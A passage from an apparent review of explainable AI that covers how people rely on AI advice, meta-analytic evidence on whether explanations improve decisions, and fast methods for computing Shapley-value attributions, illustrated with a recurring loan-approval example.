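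$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where the user switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where the user keeps their own right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was right and the AI wrong}}$$

Suppose that a loan officer and the AI disagree about 60 applicants. The AI is right about 40 of them, and the officer switches to its answer in 30 of those cases, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 0.75. The officer is right about the other 20 but keeps their own answer in only 5 cases, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 0.25. The officer ends with 35 correct decisions, more than the 20 they would have made without the AI but fewer than the 40 they would have made by always following it.

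This officer switched in 30 of 40 cases when the advice was right (75%) and in 15 of 20 when it was wrong (also 75%). The officer could not tell good advice from bad, and a person who switched at random three times out of four would do equally well on average. Whenever RAIR and RSR add up to 1, the user's switching is unrelated to the quality of the advice. A sum above 1 means the user can tell good advice from bad to some degree.

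Suppose the officer receives one of two explanations. The first only makes the advice more convincing, while the second helps the officer see when the advice is wrong.

| | RAIR | RSR | Correct out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice without an explanation | 0.75 | 0.25 | 35 |
| With a convincing explanation | 0.90 | 0.10 | 38 |
| With an informative explanation | 0.80 | 0.60 | 44 |
| Always following the AI | 1.00 | 0.00 | 40 |

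The convincing explanation improves accuracy only because the AI is right in most of the disagreements, yet it would look like a success in an experiment that recorded only accuracy. If the AI were right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements, the same change in behaviour would reduce the officer's correct decisions from 25 to 22.

According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when RAIR and RSR are high enough that the human and the AI together outperform either alone. With a RAIR of 0.75, the officer in the example would need an RSR above 0.50 to beat the AI.

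The two measures exclude every case in which the user and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defends this because agreement doesn't clearly show whether the user relied on the system. However, the measures therefore miss cases where both are wrong and nobody notices. Other researchers measure reliance differently, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field's measures, finds limited research on which of them are valid across domains.

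Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes the behavior researchers are trying to observe. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who had to answer first agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its advice immediately. A high RSR in the laboratory may therefore not carry over to an office where the AI's score is already on the screen.

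### What people do with an explanation in front of them

In an experiment, Spillner and colleagues applied these measures to the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction from a table of grades, credits, family background and debts, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Three of the four groups also saw which features had counted for or against the suggestion, shown as highlights in the table, a bar chart or text.

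Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. But the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so participants could have done just as well by accepting every suggestion. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 48% of cases, a RAIR of 0.48. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 66% of cases, an RSR of 0.66. The sum of 1.14 shows a modest ability to tell good suggestions from bad.

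Written explanations did not improve that ability in people with no previous experience of AI. These participants switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, almost exactly like the loan officer in the invented example. Among people with AI experience, the figures for the same explanations were 51.1% and 36.9%.

In the second round of data collection, the researchers also hid an instruction inside one of the explanations, asking participants to choose the incorrect option to prove that they were reading. Of those shown the instruction, 87% missed it. Spillner and colleagues at first suspected that these people weren't taking the task seriously, but they were about as accurate as participants in an earlier laboratory test. Final answers given in under two seconds were also right more often than those that took more than 20 seconds (75.1% against 66.8%), perhaps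 because people spent longer on the harder cases.

A better explanation is that people read when they have a reason to. The instruction was in the easiest of the 15 cases, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and across the experiment participants spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that disagreed. This is a problem for human oversight, because if a biased model and a biased loan officer reach the same decision, the officer is unlikely to read the explanation that would reveal the bias.

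The comparison between formats is less reliable. The team had planned a different study and chose this analysis only after seeing the results. In the round that produced the highlighting, they set the AI's suggestions in advance and then created explanations to match. The text and bar charts came from a later round that used a real model and SHAP, so differences between the formats could partly be due to differences between the two systems.

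Other experiments also suggest that explanations mainly make advice more convincing. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples from the data had a higher RAIR than those who saw only feature attributions, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. The margins of error put the increase anywhere between 0.3% and 32.9%, and the decrease between 1.0% and 24.6%. According to *Explain To Decide*, Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

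*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the recommendation down into parts. However, the explanations did not help people reject wrong advice, which they overrode in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

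### The combined evidence on decisions

Single experiments differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many, gives a better idea of the average effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured correct decisions on tasks with two possible answers and had a separate control group. Haag expressed each effect as a standardised difference, the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

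Most of the benefit of AI advice with an explanation came from the advice. The combination improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with both advice and an explanation would outperform about 70% of people working alone and about 54% of those who had only the advice.

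Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants excluded after the fact. The estimated benefit over plain advice was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

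The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. Feature attributions had an estimated effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these estimates were too uncertain for Haag to rank the three. Which explanation is most useful may still depend on the task. A counterfactual could be what a refused applicant needs, even if it is little help to someone who must classify a case quickly.

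Explanations can also help a great deal in some cases even when their average effect is near zero. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested experts on tasks from their own work and gave some of them heatmaps, which use colour to mark the parts of an image that influenced the AI. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate with the AI's output alone. An expert in this task can look at the marked spot and see whether something is wrong, whereas a bar chart about a student's debts doesn't let anyone check in a similar way whether that student will drop out.

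In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) blame much of the disagreement in this field on poorly described tasks, experiments without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users. Their explanation fits the difference between the factory experts and the paid online participants, but it doesn't prove that expertise caused it.

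Haag left out studies that asked participants to predict the model's output and studies that showed explanations only after the task, to help people learn for the next one. His analysis therefore can't show whether explanations help developers find faults or teach users something over time. Most of the studies he included used post-hoc explanations, such as LIME and SHAP, and he leaves a comparison with models that are readable by design to future research.

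### How few methods reach a test with people

The studies in the meta-analysis are a tiny part of the literature on explainable AI. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team read those papers, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 had tested their explanations on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

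That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so a paper that mentioned its user study only in the main text counted as untested. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025), which calls for better user studies, analysed 607 papers that contained one, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap* reports a higher share in its field, where experts or users had assessed the explanations in 104 of 371 papers (28%). By all these counts, most papers offer no such test.

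Many of the tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not state how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Pičulin and colleagues add that most studies don't compare the explanation with a baseline or a placebo. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but has no connection with the model, so researchers can use it to measure how much of a benefit comes from seeing any explanation at all.

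### Does the explanation supply something the person lacks?

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be poor, people may have misused it, or the decisions may have had no room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman designed their decision-theoretic test to distinguish these possibilities. It requires a task with a correct answer, a set of possible actions, and a payoff for each combination of action and correct answer. The test then compares people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each answer is correct given the available information and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

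For example, suppose the four scores of the loan model from the first section are the true probabilities of repayment, and a decision is correct if the officer approves someone who will repay or refuses someone who won't. Suppose also that the officer looks only at income, approving high earners and refusing everyone else.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Someone who knows nothing about the applicant | 50% |
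| The officer, looking only at income | 60% |
| The officer with an explanation | 65% |
| An ideal reasoner who knows income and recent loans | 70% |

Guo and colleagues define three values from such figures. The theoretic value, here 20 points, is the difference between knowing nothing and making perfect use of the facts. The human-complementary value, 10 points, is the part of it that the officer's own decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value, 5 points, is the improvement the explanation produces, which researchers measure in an experiment. Here the explanation achieved half of the 10 points possible.

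The table also illustrates a proof in the paper. Feature attributions and counterfactuals are calculated from the input and the model, so they give an ideal reasoner no information about the applicant beyond what the input and output already contain. No explanation could therefore raise the 70%. If explanations help people, it is because people don't use all the information they have. An explanation that draws attention to the recent loan could help this officer by up to 10 points, but one that mentions only income would not help.

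Guo and colleagues use this framework to dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. They reply that an explanation can contain little information about the answer and still help people decide when to trust their own knowledge, for example by warning that the model is unreliable for a certain group. But the user must already know something about the task or the model. Someone who doesn't has no basis for judging either the advice or the explanation, and would benefit only if the explanation stated directly how likely the advice was to be correct.

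The team applied the test to two earlier experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They did this poorly without help, capturing only about a fifth of the theoretical value. The explanations had large potential value, and all of them improved decisions. A heatmap of the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

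However, the experiment also tested a placebo heatmap that highlighted words at random, and this raised accuracy by 7 points. The margins of error for the real and random heatmaps overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10), so little, if any, of the benefit can clearly be attributed to information about the model. Guo and colleagues treat the three results as a success for their framework and say little about the placebo result. Highlighted words may have made people read more closely or made the AI seem more credible, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which.

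In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Nearly all the explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already contained, which is plausible for a task that most readers can do unaided. The explanations' effects ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues say that their test, run beforehand, would have predicted this failure. They recommend a pilot study without explanations to find out what people miss, so that designers can choose explanations that supply it. They already knew the results of both experiments, however, so the test's ability to predict still needs to be checked on a new one.

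In a medical example, a model predicted heart problems from chest X-rays. On their own, similar cases from the data were more informative than LIME or SHAP. But none of the explanations added much to the decisions derived from radiologists' written reports. These explanations may therefore offer radiologists little new information, though they could still help a less experienced doctor.

The test is harder to apply when the inputs are images or text. Nearly every X-ray is unique, so an ideal reasoner who learned from a limited dataset could memorise the answer for each one and appear perfect. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar inputs and check the result on held-out cases. Their estimates therefore depend partly on how well the groups preserve the details that matter.

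Their last experiment, on error-finding, used two language models, one trained on toxic online comments and the other on harmless ones. The task was to judge which model had produced a given piece of text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into separate patterns. They listed one to five of the most important patterns, with a short description of each.

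Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of a human judge. The same model had written the descriptions of the patterns. An ideal reasoner needed only three patterns to come close to the best possible result, but Qwen3-14B gained nothing measurable from one or two patterns, 2 percentage points from three and 4 points from five. Guo and colleagues conclude that much of the available information went unused, and suggest training as one way to improve this. The experiment shows how well Qwen3-14B can use its own descriptions, and a human auditor might do better or worse.

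## Can explanations be computed in real time?

Even an explanation that contains exactly the information a loan officer needs is useless if it arrives after the decision. The time needed to compute an explanation depends on the method. An ICE curve with 50 points takes 50 model calls. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known, can take millions. Much of the research on real-time explanation is therefore on computing Shapley values faster.

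### Why Shapley values take so long

An exact calculation needs an average output for each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, twenty have just over a million and thirty have more than a billion. Each average takes one model call for every reference record used to fill in the missing features. With 20 features, 100 reference records and a thousandth of a second per call, an exact explanation of one decision would take about 29 hours.

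KernelSHAP shortens this by sampling subsets of features, but it needs more samples to be accurate as the number of features grows. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja et al., 2026) applied KernelSHAP to a neural network that predicts how a disturbance moves through a fluid, treating each measuring point as a feature. With 64 points and 1,024 model calls, KernelSHAP's typical error was 5% of the size of the attributions. With 1,024 points and 2,048 calls, the error was 28 times their size, which made the result useless. Both errors were measured against a reference estimate that took 300,000 calls.

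### Using the structure of the model

Some models allow Shapley values to be computed without sampling. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) notes that in a linear model whose missing features count as zero, each Shapley value is the feature's weight times its value.

Decision trees allow a less obvious shortcut. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact values for models that add up the outputs of many trees. For example, we can write the loan model from the first section as a tree that splits applicants by income and then by recent loan, with one of the four scores at each end point, or leaf. At each split, the calculation follows the applicant's own branch if the feature is known. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. If only the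 recent loan is known, each income group gets half the weight, which gives the same average of 0.40 as before.

The slow way is to repeat this for every subset. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and works out how much weight reaches each leaf from all the subsets together. For the applicant with a high income and a recent loan, the weights are:

| Leaf | Score | Nothing known | Only income known | Only loan known | Both known | Contribution to the loan's Shapley value |
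|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, no loan | 0.70 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0875 |
| Low income, loan | 0.10 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | +0.0125 |
| High income, no loan | 0.50 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −0.1875 |
| High income, loan | 0.70 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | +0.2625 |

The last column is the leaf's score multiplied by the average change in its weight when the loan becomes known. In the bottom row, the weight rises by 1/4 if income is unknown and by 1/2 if it is known, an average of 0.375, so the contribution is 0.375 × 0.70. The four contributions add to zero, the same Shapley value as before.

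TreeSHAP keeps one total for each subset size, because a column for every subset would take too long to compute with many features. This works because the weights in the Shapley formula depend only on subset size. TreeSHAP also considers only the features on the path to each leaf. For $n$ features and $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, computation time grows in proportion to $TLD^2$ instead of $TL2^n$. With 100 features and trees of depth 10, the last factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues report that a model with 1,000 such trees took 0.08 seconds to explain.

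The Saabas method, an earlier method for trees, is even simpler. It follows the applicant down the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its split, so in effect it uses a single order of the features. If the loan tree splits on income first, income and the loan each receive +0.10. If it splits on the loan first, the loan receives −0.10 and income +0.30. The method would therefore give different explanations for two trees that give every applicant the same score. In a small study by Lundberg and colleagues, 34 crowd workers saw a tree in which a cough and a fever together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and divided the 60 points between the symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is also the Shapley answer. The study supports this way of dividing credit, but it didn't test whether the numbers help anyone make a decision.

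According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), TreeSHAP users can choose either the proportions of training cases at each split or a separate dataset as the reference data, and the two can give different values for the same applicant. Later versions of TreeSHAP are faster. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) mentions one for graphics processors and another that stores intermediate results for reuse, and adds an exact algorithm whose running time grows only linearly.

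Computing explanations quickly is hardly a problem any more for a lender whose model consists of decision trees, but neural networks have no equally good shortcut. DeepSHAP, which passes contributions backwards through a network's layers, is only a heuristic for complex architectures, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

### Training a second model to predict explanations

An amortised explainer is a second model that receives a case and outputs all its attributions in a single computation. The obvious way to train one is to show it many cases with their correct Shapley values, but computing those is the very expense that developers want to avoid. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way around this by using the least-squares problem that KernelSHAP solves:

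$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\bigr)^2\Bigr]\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i=v(F)-v(\emptyset)$$

As before, $v(S)$ is the average output when only the features in $S$ are known, and KernelSHAP's weights determine how often each subset appears. The attributions of the features in a subset should add up as closely as possible to the change in output from knowing those features.

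In the loan example, income alone changes the expected score by +0.10 and the loan alone changes it by −0.10. The Shapley split gives income all of the 0.20 and has a total squared error of 0.020. Every other split has a larger error. For example, giving 0.15 to income and 0.05 to the loan has an error of 0.025.

KernelSHAP solves this problem from scratch for every applicant. FastSHAP replaces the separate numbers $\phi_i$ with the outputs $\phi_i(x;\theta)$ of a neural network and minimises the error over many cases at once:

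$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Each training step takes a case $x$ and a random subset of its features, and runs the model with only those features known. It compares the resulting change in output with the sum of the network's attributions for those features, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Jethani and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the best solution gives the exact Shapley values, even though training never uses them. A final correction divides any gap between the sum of all the attributions and the model's output equally among the features.

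FastSHAP was tested on four datasets, covering incomes, bank marketing, bankruptcies and online news, with 12 to 96 features each. Accuracy was measured against KernelSHAP's estimates after it had run until they converged. On three of the four datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per case to match the accuracy FastSHAP achieved in one pass.

FastSHAP's default way of handling missing features affects what its attributions mean. Jethani and colleagues train a separate surrogate model to imitate the original model's outputs when some features are blank. Calling the surrogate once saves time because it replaces averaging over many reference records. But the surrogate uses correlations to make up for the missing information, so a feature that the original model never uses can receive credit, as with the conditional definition of SHAP values. FastSHAP also allows other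 ways of removing features.

An amortised explainer is trained to minimise average error, so its explanation for a single applicant may still be inaccurate. A KernelSHAP user can draw more samples to see whether the numbers settle, but an amortised explainer returns the same numbers every time, so rerunning it does not expose errors. It will probably be least accurate for applicants unlike those in its training data, who may have particular reason to ask for an explanation.

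One extension of FastSHAP, *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025), trains an explainer for weighted Shapley values, which give extra influence to small subsets or to large ones. Unlike standard Shapley values, these don't automatically add up to the model's output. The explainer took 1.42 seconds for 1,000 images, the same as FastSHAP, while Integrated Gradients took 147 seconds. To compare quality, Panda and colleagues revealed pixels in order of estimated importance and measured how often the classifier named the right class. FW-Shapley scored 27% higher than FastSHAP on average. This is evidence that it finds informative pixels, but it doesn't show that its values are accurate, because calculating the true values for images of this size would take too much computation.

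FastSHAP also requires every case to have the same list of features, a restriction that OperatorSHAP removes. OperatorSHAP explains neural operators, which are networks that imitate physical simulations and accept measurements from any number of sensors in any positions. Its explainer produces a map of importance over the whole area, and adding up the map over a region gives that region's attribution. In the fluid task above, its typical error with 1,024 points was 48% of the size of the attributions, far lower than KernelSHAP's. With 64 points, KernelSHAP was more accurate, with an error of 5% compared with OperatorSHAP's 10%.

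Integrated Gradients did better than OperatorSHAP at both sizes in this task without training an explainer, but it needs the model's internal rates of change and took somewhat longer. When Stiller and colleagues replaced the numerical output with a yes-or-no result, Integrated Gradients failed completely, while OperatorSHAP still gave useful answers. A tiny change in the input almost never flips a yes-or-no result, so the rate of change is zero, and so is every attribution. The same problem would arise if someone applied Integrated Gradients to a lender's final "approve" or "refuse" instead of the score behind it.

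### When does an amortised explainer pay for itself?

Training an explainer takes a great deal of computation before the first explanation appears. The number of explanations needed to recover this cost is

$$N=\frac{\text{training time}}{\text{time saved per explanation}}.$$

Suppose a lender spends ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, training an explainer that saves 12 seconds per explanation. The lender recovers the training time after 3,000 explanations. That takes six days if it explains 500 decisions a day, but 600 days if it explains only the five refusals a day that applicants question.

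This assumes that the model stays unchanged. If the lender replaces its model every month, it must retrain or at least update the explainer each time, and the count of explanations restarts from zero. At 50 explanations a day, the explainer would produce only 1,500 in a month, and running KernelSHAP for each one would take less computation.

Measured break-even points can be much higher. Stiller and colleagues counted model evaluations instead of seconds and found that OperatorSHAP had to produce 11,000 to 370,000 explanations before it saved as many evaluations as its training had used. The number depended on the task and on the method it replaced. They concede that few people outside industry will need so many explanations before the model changes.

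Panda and colleagues trained an estimator to find mislabeled images by estimating how much each training image contributed to a classifier's results. Once trained, it took 1.3 minutes to do a job that took an established method 456 minutes, making it about 350 times faster. Including the 30 minutes of training, it was still about 14 times faster.

Response time matters as well as total computing time. A fraud analyst who must decide within a few seconds can't use an explanation that takes 12 seconds, so a bank may choose to train a faster explainer even if training it takes more computing time than it ever saves. For appeals, the slower method is fast enough, and its accuracy is easier to check.

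### Building the attributions into the predictor

A developer who hasn't yet chosen a model can avoid using a separate explainer. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) describes ViaSHAP, a network that outputs one number per feature and then adds these numbers to make its prediction.

Attributions that add up to the prediction are not necessarily meaningful, because a network could assign its whole prediction to one feature and zero to the rest. ViaSHAP's training therefore combines the prediction error with the FastSHAP error multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The same network produces both the predictions and the attributions used in the FastSHAP error. It makes a prediction with some features removed, and training pushes that prediction towards the sum of the attributions it gave the remaining features when all features were present.

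Alkhatib and colleagues compared four versions of ViaSHAP with standard methods on 25 datasets. The best version used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection between its units. It ranked highest on average for predictive performance, although its lead over the tree-based methods XGBoost and random forests could be due to chance. The two versions built from ordinary neural networks ranked below all the competitors. Every method ran with default settings, so tuning might have changed the order. The best version's attributions were also closer to the true Shapley values than the attributions from a FastSHAP explainer trained to explain the same model.

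ViaSHAP's attributions sum exactly to its prediction, but the model is not readable in the way an Explainable Boosting Machine is. A recent loan's contribution in an Explainable Boosting Machine depends only on the loan, while in ViaSHAP it can depend on everything else about the applicant, through a calculation that nobody can follow. The loan might contribute zero for one applicant and −0.20 for another, and the list of contributions wouldn't show why. Alkhatib and colleagues themselves warn that fast, easily available explanations could lead to superficial trust.

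*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) keeps the model readable by making it additive, with one term per feature and, if necessary, further terms for pairs or larger groups. A feature's Shapley value is then its own term plus an equal share of every group term it belongs to. In the loan case, each feature gets half of the pair's +0.20, so income's value is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the loan's is −0.10 + 0.10 = 0. The reader can also see the interaction as a separate term.

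Ordinary training doesn't determine how much of an effect belongs to a pair of features and how much to each feature alone. InstaSHAP determines this split by using the same least-squares objective with random subsets of features, counting a term only when all its features are in the subset. In tests on artificial data, it approximated Shapley values better than FastSHAP did.

The connection also leads to a test of whether SHAP suits a dataset. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP can answer every question about a class of models only if those models contain no interactions between features. They therefore suggest training an additive model with single-feature terms and comparing its accuracy with the complex model's. On photographs of 200 bird species, a neural network was right 65.0% of the time and the additive model 33.2%. They take this gap as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies what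 the network does.

The loan model would also fail the test. The best additive model without a pair term gives the applicant 0.50 instead of 0.70, which turns an approval into a refusal. But passing would not prove that SHAP is safe to use, because two equally accurate models can score the same applicant differently. A stricter check, which Enouen and Liu also mention, is to train the additive model to copy the complex model's outputs. Failing the test is also inconclusive, since a better-designed additive model might have been more accurate.

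Sometimes the test shows that the complex model is unnecessary. When predicting which type of tree covers a piece of land, a neural network was 80.4% accurate and the single-feature model 72.4%. An additive model with some interaction terms was 82.2% accurate, so a developer could use it instead of the neural network and have no opaque model to explain.

### ShapPFN: predictions and attributions for a new table

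ViaSHAP has to be trained separately on each dataset, whereas a tabular foundation model is trained once on a large number of artificial tables. Given a new table of past cases with known outcomes, the foundation model predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) added ViaSHAP's approach to such a model to create ShapPFN. It outputs a base value for the whole table and a contribution for every feature of each new case. The sum of the base value and a case's contributions determines its prediction.

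The training loss again compares the sum of the contributions from a subset of features with the model's output when the other features are missing. To simulate missing features, Sena and Azevedo fill in values from randomly chosen rows of the table. They trained ShapPFN on 256,000 artificial datasets, which took about 3,000 seconds, compared with 250 seconds for a similar model without attributions.

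They compared ShapPFN's attributions with KernelSHAP's on 14 datasets, using 50 test cases from each. KernelSHAP took an average of 610 seconds per dataset, or about 12 seconds per case, while ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds per dataset, or about a thousandth of a second per case. However, a few slow datasets raised KernelSHAP's average. Its times ranged from 3.5 to 4,016 seconds, with a median of about 114, or 2.3 seconds per case. If each explanation saved 2.3 seconds, the lender in the earlier example would need about 16,000 explanations, rather than 3,000, to make up the time spent on training. ShapPFN's extra training matters less, since one trained model serves any number of tables.

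The two methods agreed closely, with a mean R² of 0.963 (1 is a perfect match). When Sena and Azevedo trained the same architecture without the Shapley loss, R² fell to 0.179, even though the model still made its predictions by adding up the contributions. Contributions that add up correctly can therefore be poor estimates of the Shapley values. Even with the loss, the two methods didn't always rank the features in the same order. The rank correlation averaged 0.954 but was only 0.848 on one dataset. A lender that reports "the main reason" for a refusal depends on this ranking.

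The cost in predictive performance was modest. Sena and Azevedo measured it with ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one:

| Model | Mean ROC-AUC over 45 datasets |
|---|---|
| TabPFN v2, a leading tabular foundation model | 0.872 |
| Random forest | 0.851 |
| ShapPFN | 0.848 |
| NanoTabPFN, a small model without attributions | 0.848 |
| ShapPFN trained without the Shapley loss | 0.837 |

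ShapPFN is as accurate as the small model on which it is based, so producing attributions seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. But ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so a user who needs the accuracy of TabPFN v2 can't use it to explain that model's predictions.

Sena and Azevedo also tested the attributions on a narrower range of datasets than the predictions. KernelSHAP was too slow on wider tables, so they checked the attributions only on datasets with 11 columns or fewer. Their performance tests include a set of 1,000 credit applicants with 21 columns, on which ShapPFN scored 0.822, but they did not measure how accurate its explanations of those credit decisions are. The artificial training tables had only two to five features, which is a reason for caution about wider ones.

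High agreement with KernelSHAP also doesn't establish faithfulness, because it shows only that ShapPFN closely approximates the results of a slower method. Even a perfect approximation would have KernelSHAP's weaknesses, including the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

### Models that keep changing

Some models learn from a stream of data and change slightly with every new observation. An explanation of last week's model may be wrong today, and recalculating it in full after every update would be too slow. Incremental methods keep a running estimate and adjust it as each observation arrives. They typically give older observations less weight. If the newest observation has a weight of 1% in the running average, one from 100 steps earlier has about 37% of that weight.

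*iSAGE* (2023) does this for global importance. SAGE values are Shapley values that divide the improvement in a model's accuracy, measured across many cases, among its features, so they show which features the model's performance depends on. In a test on electricity-market data, iSAGE revealed a change in the model that followed a change in the market. A simpler incremental method, which measures how much worse predictions become when a feature's values are shuffled, also detected it. The paper also gives an example in which a change in importance exposes a faulty sensor.

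*iPDP* (2023) applies the same idea to partial dependence plots and distinguishes two kinds of change. In real concept drift, the relationship between the features and the outcome changes, and the model changes with it. In virtual drift, only the mix of cases changes, but this can alter an explanation even when the model stays the same. If the share of high earners among the lender's applicants rises from a half to three quarters, the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the same applicant's Shapley values change from 0.20 to 0.10 for income and from zero to 0.05 for the recent loan. Someone who watched only the attributions might wrongly conclude that the lender had changed its rule.

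Both methods describe the model's general behaviour, so they suit the staff who monitor it but not an applicant who wants to know the reasons for one decision. To explain that decision, the lender must keep the version of the model that made it, along with its reference data, because the version in use at the time of an appeal may give a different score and different reasons.

### Which fast methods still work on any model?

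An auditor who can query a lender's model but not inspect it needs a model-agnostic method. Several of the fast methods no longer qualify.

| Method | What it requires | Model-agnostic? |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | The splits and leaves of the trees | No |
| FastSHAP, FW-Shapley | Many model outputs, to train an explainer | Yes, but each model needs its own explainer |
| OperatorSHAP | The same, for inputs spread over space | Yes, within that field |
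| ViaSHAP, ShapPFN | Use of this model as the predictor | No |
| InstaSHAP | Use of an additive model as the predictor, or as an imitation of another model | No; an imitation explains only itself |
| iSAGE, iPDP | Model outputs as new cases arrive | Yes |

With an amortised explainer, the applicant's explanation comes from a second opaque model, which the lender has trained. That model could be inaccurate through carelessness or by design. An auditor who can query the scoring model can check the explainer by running KernelSHAP on a random sample of cases. At 12 seconds each, 100 cases would take 20 minutes. Large disagreements would reveal a bad explainer, but this check wouldn't detect a scoring model built to deceive KernelSHAP itself.

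## What can users learn by exploring a model visually?

Explanation dashboards show several charts of one model and let the user change an applicant's data, select a group of cases, compare two models, or move from one decision to the model's average behaviour. Users can choose each chart after seeing the last, whereas a fixed chart is limited to the question its designer had in mind. Dashboards depend on the model and its explainer responding within a second, so that users can follow one question immediately with another.

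### A session with the loan model

Suppose a loan officer opens a dashboard for the applicant with a high income and a recent loan, and the loan's attribution is zero.

| What the officer does | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Opens the attribution chart | Score 0.70 (approved); income +0.20, recent loan 0.00 |
| Removes the recent loan and reruns the model | Score 0.50 (refused) |
| Plots the applicant's score with and without a loan, beside the average for everyone | The applicant's score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 with a loan; the average falls from 0.60 to 0.40 |
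| Splits the plot by income | High earners rise from 0.50 to 0.70; low earners fall from 0.70 to 0.10 |

A single edit reveals the effect behind the zero, but an officer who stopped there might wrongly conclude that recent loans help everyone. The comparison with the average rules this out, and the split by income shows why. A printed report could have included the last chart only if someone had known in advance that income and loans interact.

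### Inside the What-If Tool

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google dashboard that works with any model it can query. The dashboard draws each record as a dot, and users can sort and colour the dots by any feature or by whether the model was right. Clicking on a dot opens its record, which users can edit before rerunning the model. They can also plot how the output changes with one feature, for one record or averaged over all records.

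One example uses census data and two models, a neural network and a simple linear one, that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The models give different predictions for one person, who reported capital gains of $3,411. The network gives this person a score of 0.336 for a high income. Raising the gains to $20,000 lifts the score to 0.991, so the network seems to link larger gains to a higher income. Yet the most similar person whom the network classifies as a high earner has no capital gains.

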